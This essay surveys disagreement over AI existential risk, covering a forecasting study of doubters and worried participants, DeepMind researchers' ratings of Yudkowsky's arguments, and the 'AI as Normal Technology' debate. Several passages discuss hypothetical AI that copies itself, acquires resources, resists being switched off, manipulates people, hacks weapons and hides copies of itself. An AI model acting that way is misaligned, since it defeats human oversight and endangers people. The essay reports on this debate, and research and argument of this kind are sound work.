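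The doubters had little to do with even the small fall from 25 to 20 per cent. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Such an outcome isn't unusual. Researchers asked scholars who had worked with an opponent in this way whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 41 per cent said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

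### Which premises did they dispute?

The doubters mostly accepted that people would build very capable AI this century, whereas many of the researchers Gates interviewed doubted that AGI would come soon or at all. The doubters and the worried participants disagreed mainly about what goals very capable AI systems would have and what they could do to achieve them. The median worried participant gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02 per cent for the median doubter, a 600-fold difference. For extinction caused by people misusing AI, the figures were 0.5 and 0.03 per cent, only about a 17-fold difference.

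Blake pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but nobody has tried to kill every one. An AI system might be equally indifferent to humans, and few of its possible goals would require killing them all. Worried participants answered that indifference wouldn't protect anyone, because a system could use up what people need to live or remove them as a threat to its plans. The doubters also thought AI would need much better robots to kill everyone, and that even then some people in remote places would survive.

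The two sides were much closer about the long run. FRI asked about a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The doubters gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. But the worried group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the doubters spread it over the whole period. Some of the agreement comes from including outcomes milder than extinction. Still, several doubters found even their low figures for this century alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

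### What would change their minds?

Participants and staff suggested about 250 developments that might bring the two sides closer, most of them by 2030. FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants then estimated how likely each development was and how they would judge the risk if it happened.

The most useful question was whether independent testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows how the answer would affect Blake and Yael, a worried participant.

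| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before knowing the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Testers don't find them | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15 per cent chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5 per cent. If the true chance is about 22 per cent, the average gap between the two after the tests will be between 21 and 22 points, roughly one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that this would remove about 5 per cent of the disagreement. The gap would shrink if the testers found nothing, because Yael would then be less worried, but it would grow if they found the abilities.

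The groups also disagreed about how much solving alignment would reduce the risk. Both gave a 5 per cent chance that, by 2030, most people who had studied the problem carefully would think someone had found a theoretical solution. If that happened, the median worried participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25 per cent to 2 per cent. The median doubter wouldn't change theirs at all, so the doubters' confidence evidently didn't depend on anyone solving alignment.

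Each group would learn most by 2030 from finding out whether people like themselves had changed their minds, meaning superforecasters for the doubters and well-known alignment researchers for the worried group. A doubter called Gus said of the alignment researchers that "if they don't convince me now", their changing their minds later might not matter either. That is reasonable if he already thinks their reasoning is poor, but it also means that neither side gives much weight to the other's experts.

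AI has already progressed faster than some forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. In the 2023 study, the doubters gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group gave only 10 per cent. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. But neither group had expected success in mathematics to change its estimate of the risk much, so a doubter can admit to badly underestimating AI and still think extinction very unlikely.

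### How can the estimates be so far apart?

One worried participant, Teshi, noticed that the doubters imagined a list of things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while Teshi's own side imagined a list that would all have to go right for humanity to survive.

Suppose a doubter lists five things that must all go wrong for humanity to go extinct, and gives each a 25 per cent chance of going wrong. The chance that all five go wrong is about 0.1 per cent. A worried person lists five things that must all go right to avoid extinction, and gives each a 95 per cent chance of going right. The chance that at least one goes wrong is about 23 per cent. The worried person's estimate of the risk is more than 200 times as high, even though they give each step a lower chance of going wrong.

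Both calculations treat the steps as independent, which they probably aren't. A company too rushed to get a system's goals right may also be too rushed to notice warning signs, so failures are likely to come together. Allowing for this raises the doubter's estimate. It also lowers the worried person's, because successes are likely to come together too. The harder question is which list describes the world better, and that depends on whether people could recover from a single failure.

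The groups also started from different comparisons. The doubters thought the world usually changes slowly and that new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. That comparison resembles the claim about more intelligent species that Richards and colleagues criticised. One worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often humans' arrival had led to extinctions. Worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, while the doubters wanted to see dangerous behaviour first.

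Some of the gap may come from how people express ignorance as a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If you ask people how confident they are that a star *will* come up, they might say one in six, because they know of only one star. If you ask whether a star *could* come up, they might say four in six. In the same way, although FRI asked both groups the same question, doubters who count only demonstrated dangers would give a lower number than worried people who count every danger they can't rule out.

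This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, and few of the doubters were AI researchers. The participants' estimates were also unstable. The worried group estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if AI first killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. Their median answer was 37 per cent when they had ten minutes, and 17 per cent when they had about an hour for a more detailed version of the question. Nobody knows whether anyone can forecast this kind of event decades ahead.

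### Eight researchers at DeepMind

People who take the risk seriously also disagree with each other. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Two months later, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their opinions of it in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. They had all read the list, though some rated one- or two-sentence summaries of its claims. The post includes an apology for "some inevitable misrepresentation" in the summaries.

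| Yudkowsky's claim, shortened | Their view | What some of them said |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over | Mostly agreed | Much depends on how intelligent it is and how closely people monitor it |
| Training a system towards a goal doesn't give it that goal | Mostly agreed | Nobody gets this for free, but training does push in the right direction |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Divided | Western labs might cooperate for long enough to buy time |
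| Nobody can make sure what a system is like inside | Divided | Better tools for examining AI systems could change this |
| Someone must use AGI for one decisive act that stops all dangerous rivals | Mostly disagreed | People could end the danger gradually, through agreements and regulation |
| There is no plan | Mostly disagreed | The world can survive without the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants |

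They mostly accepted the parts of the argument about goals and power, but doubted that people would be unable to respond. They disagreed among themselves about whether AI would improve smoothly, whether it would become useful for safety research before it became good at deception, and whether developers could avoid building systems that pursue goals at any cost. None of these serious disagreements comes from picturing AI risk as the Terminator.

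The team also noted that people often agreed with a claim as written but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and that its ratings couldn't record the two separately. For example, one person agreed that some problems would first appear only in dangerous situations, but thought researchers could safely create similar problems beforehand.

Eight anonymous volunteers who had all chosen to work on alignment can't represent DeepMind. But they are good evidence that knowing the argument in detail and caring enough to work on the problem don't lead people to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

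### Doubting a premise without dismissing the danger

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, a claim many of his colleagues accept. He still finds it plausible that this could happen, and thinks that justifies a lot of work to prevent it.

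He also explained that fixing a model isn't simple, because it has to meet perhaps a hundred different requirements and a change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly affect the others. The most common objection in Gates's interviews was that ordinary product development will solve alignment. This difficulty makes that harder to assume, though it doesn't show that ordinary development will fail.

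Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people dismiss existential risk altogether because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape human control. In his view, this is a mistake because the main danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies. That danger would remain even if the systems did exactly what their users wanted. He also thinks that much alignment research, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

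The worried forecasters would probably disagree with Nielsen about the main danger, since they thought AI was about 24 times as likely to cause extinction deliberately as through human misuse. Someone persuaded by Nielsen and someone persuaded by Yudkowsky might both put the risk at 20 per cent but want quite different things done about it.

Many of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study accepted that AI would become very capable and could develop dangerous goals, but thought the remaining steps to catastrophe were too unlikely for the overall risk to be large. Explaining instrumental convergence to them again would probably do little to change their minds.

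### Three popular arguments against the risk

Writers worried about existential risk from AI have made their case in books and papers, while critics have often relied on interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to correct this by turning three popular objections into arguments with numbered premises. They concluded that none gives a compelling reason to dismiss the risk.

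The first objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Such talk supposedly attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate and turns lawmakers' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that politicians have continued to pass laws on present problems such as deepfakes. They admit there could be some trade-offs. Even if the objection were entirely right, it would show only that people should talk less about extinction, not that extinction is unlikely.

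The second argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed or believing the hype. On this view, society already has good reasons to guard against these failings, so it needn't spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The weakness is that it's hard to decide what counts as a human failing. If every mistake in building AI counts, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If only some mistakes count, people may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which ones.

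The third objection is that people would have many chances to stop. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. The best version comes from Richards and colleagues, who argue that AI would depend on people until they had automated power stations, mines and chip factories.

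Swoboda and colleagues answer that once a superintelligence existed, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself. This answers Schmidt well, but Richards and colleagues less well. Money and hacking don't produce computer chips unless people keep working in the factories, and Swoboda and colleagues largely assume the disputed premise that a superintelligence could get round any obstacle.

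They are more convincing about whether people could stop beforehand. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then competitors would have to agree not to build it. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab joined. A critic could reply that the labs didn't think their models were dangerous enough, and might act differently if they did. Some of the DeepMind researchers thought such cooperation was feasible.

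Swoboda and colleagues took their versions of the three objections from the popular media and weren't trying to represent any one critic exactly. That makes the objections clearer, but refuting them doesn't refute a doubter's best case. For example, none of them relies on Müller and Cannon's point about intelligence and goals or on the forecasters' doubts about long chains of reasoning.

### Would AI be a normal technology?

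In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published one of the most developed alternatives the same month. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI would change the world about as gradually as electricity or the internet did.

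The two sides have criticised each other at length. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's side, lists six claims it rejects, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Kapoor and Narayanan have since endorsed a milder position, which allows that AI could gradually match or exceed the best humans. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn that "it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

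In July 2025 people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a statement with the "AI 2027" team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a secret, rapid improvement in AI could be catastrophic.

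They even agreed about what would happen if "strong AGI" arrived within ten years, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The world would then not be normal at all. They disagreed about whether this was likely:

| | "AI as Normal Technology" | "AI 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| When strong AGI arrives | Not soon, and beyond what anyone can usefully foresee | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
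| What limits progress | Learning from the real world, and getting people to adopt AI | Mainly research, which AI will speed up enormously once it does it all |
| What keeps people safe | Controls on how people use AI, with alignment as a help | Alignment, because other controls will fail against far more capable systems |

An influential doubter of rapid, transformative AI accepts that alignment is unsolved, and the main dispute is over whether people will build such capable systems soon. Similarly, the two groups in the FRI study were closest on many near-term questions and on the very long run, and furthest apart on the decades in between.

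The joint statement is now a year old, and AI has progressed faster than either side expected. Both sides thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's recent results in mathematics make that look doubtful, at least in that field. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that a computer can check a proof within hours, whereas a new drug has to go through trials and a new way of running a company has to be tested with customers. If they are right, AI could transform mathematics long before it transforms medicine or government.

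They don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they think improving a system's design won't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI does start to improve itself.
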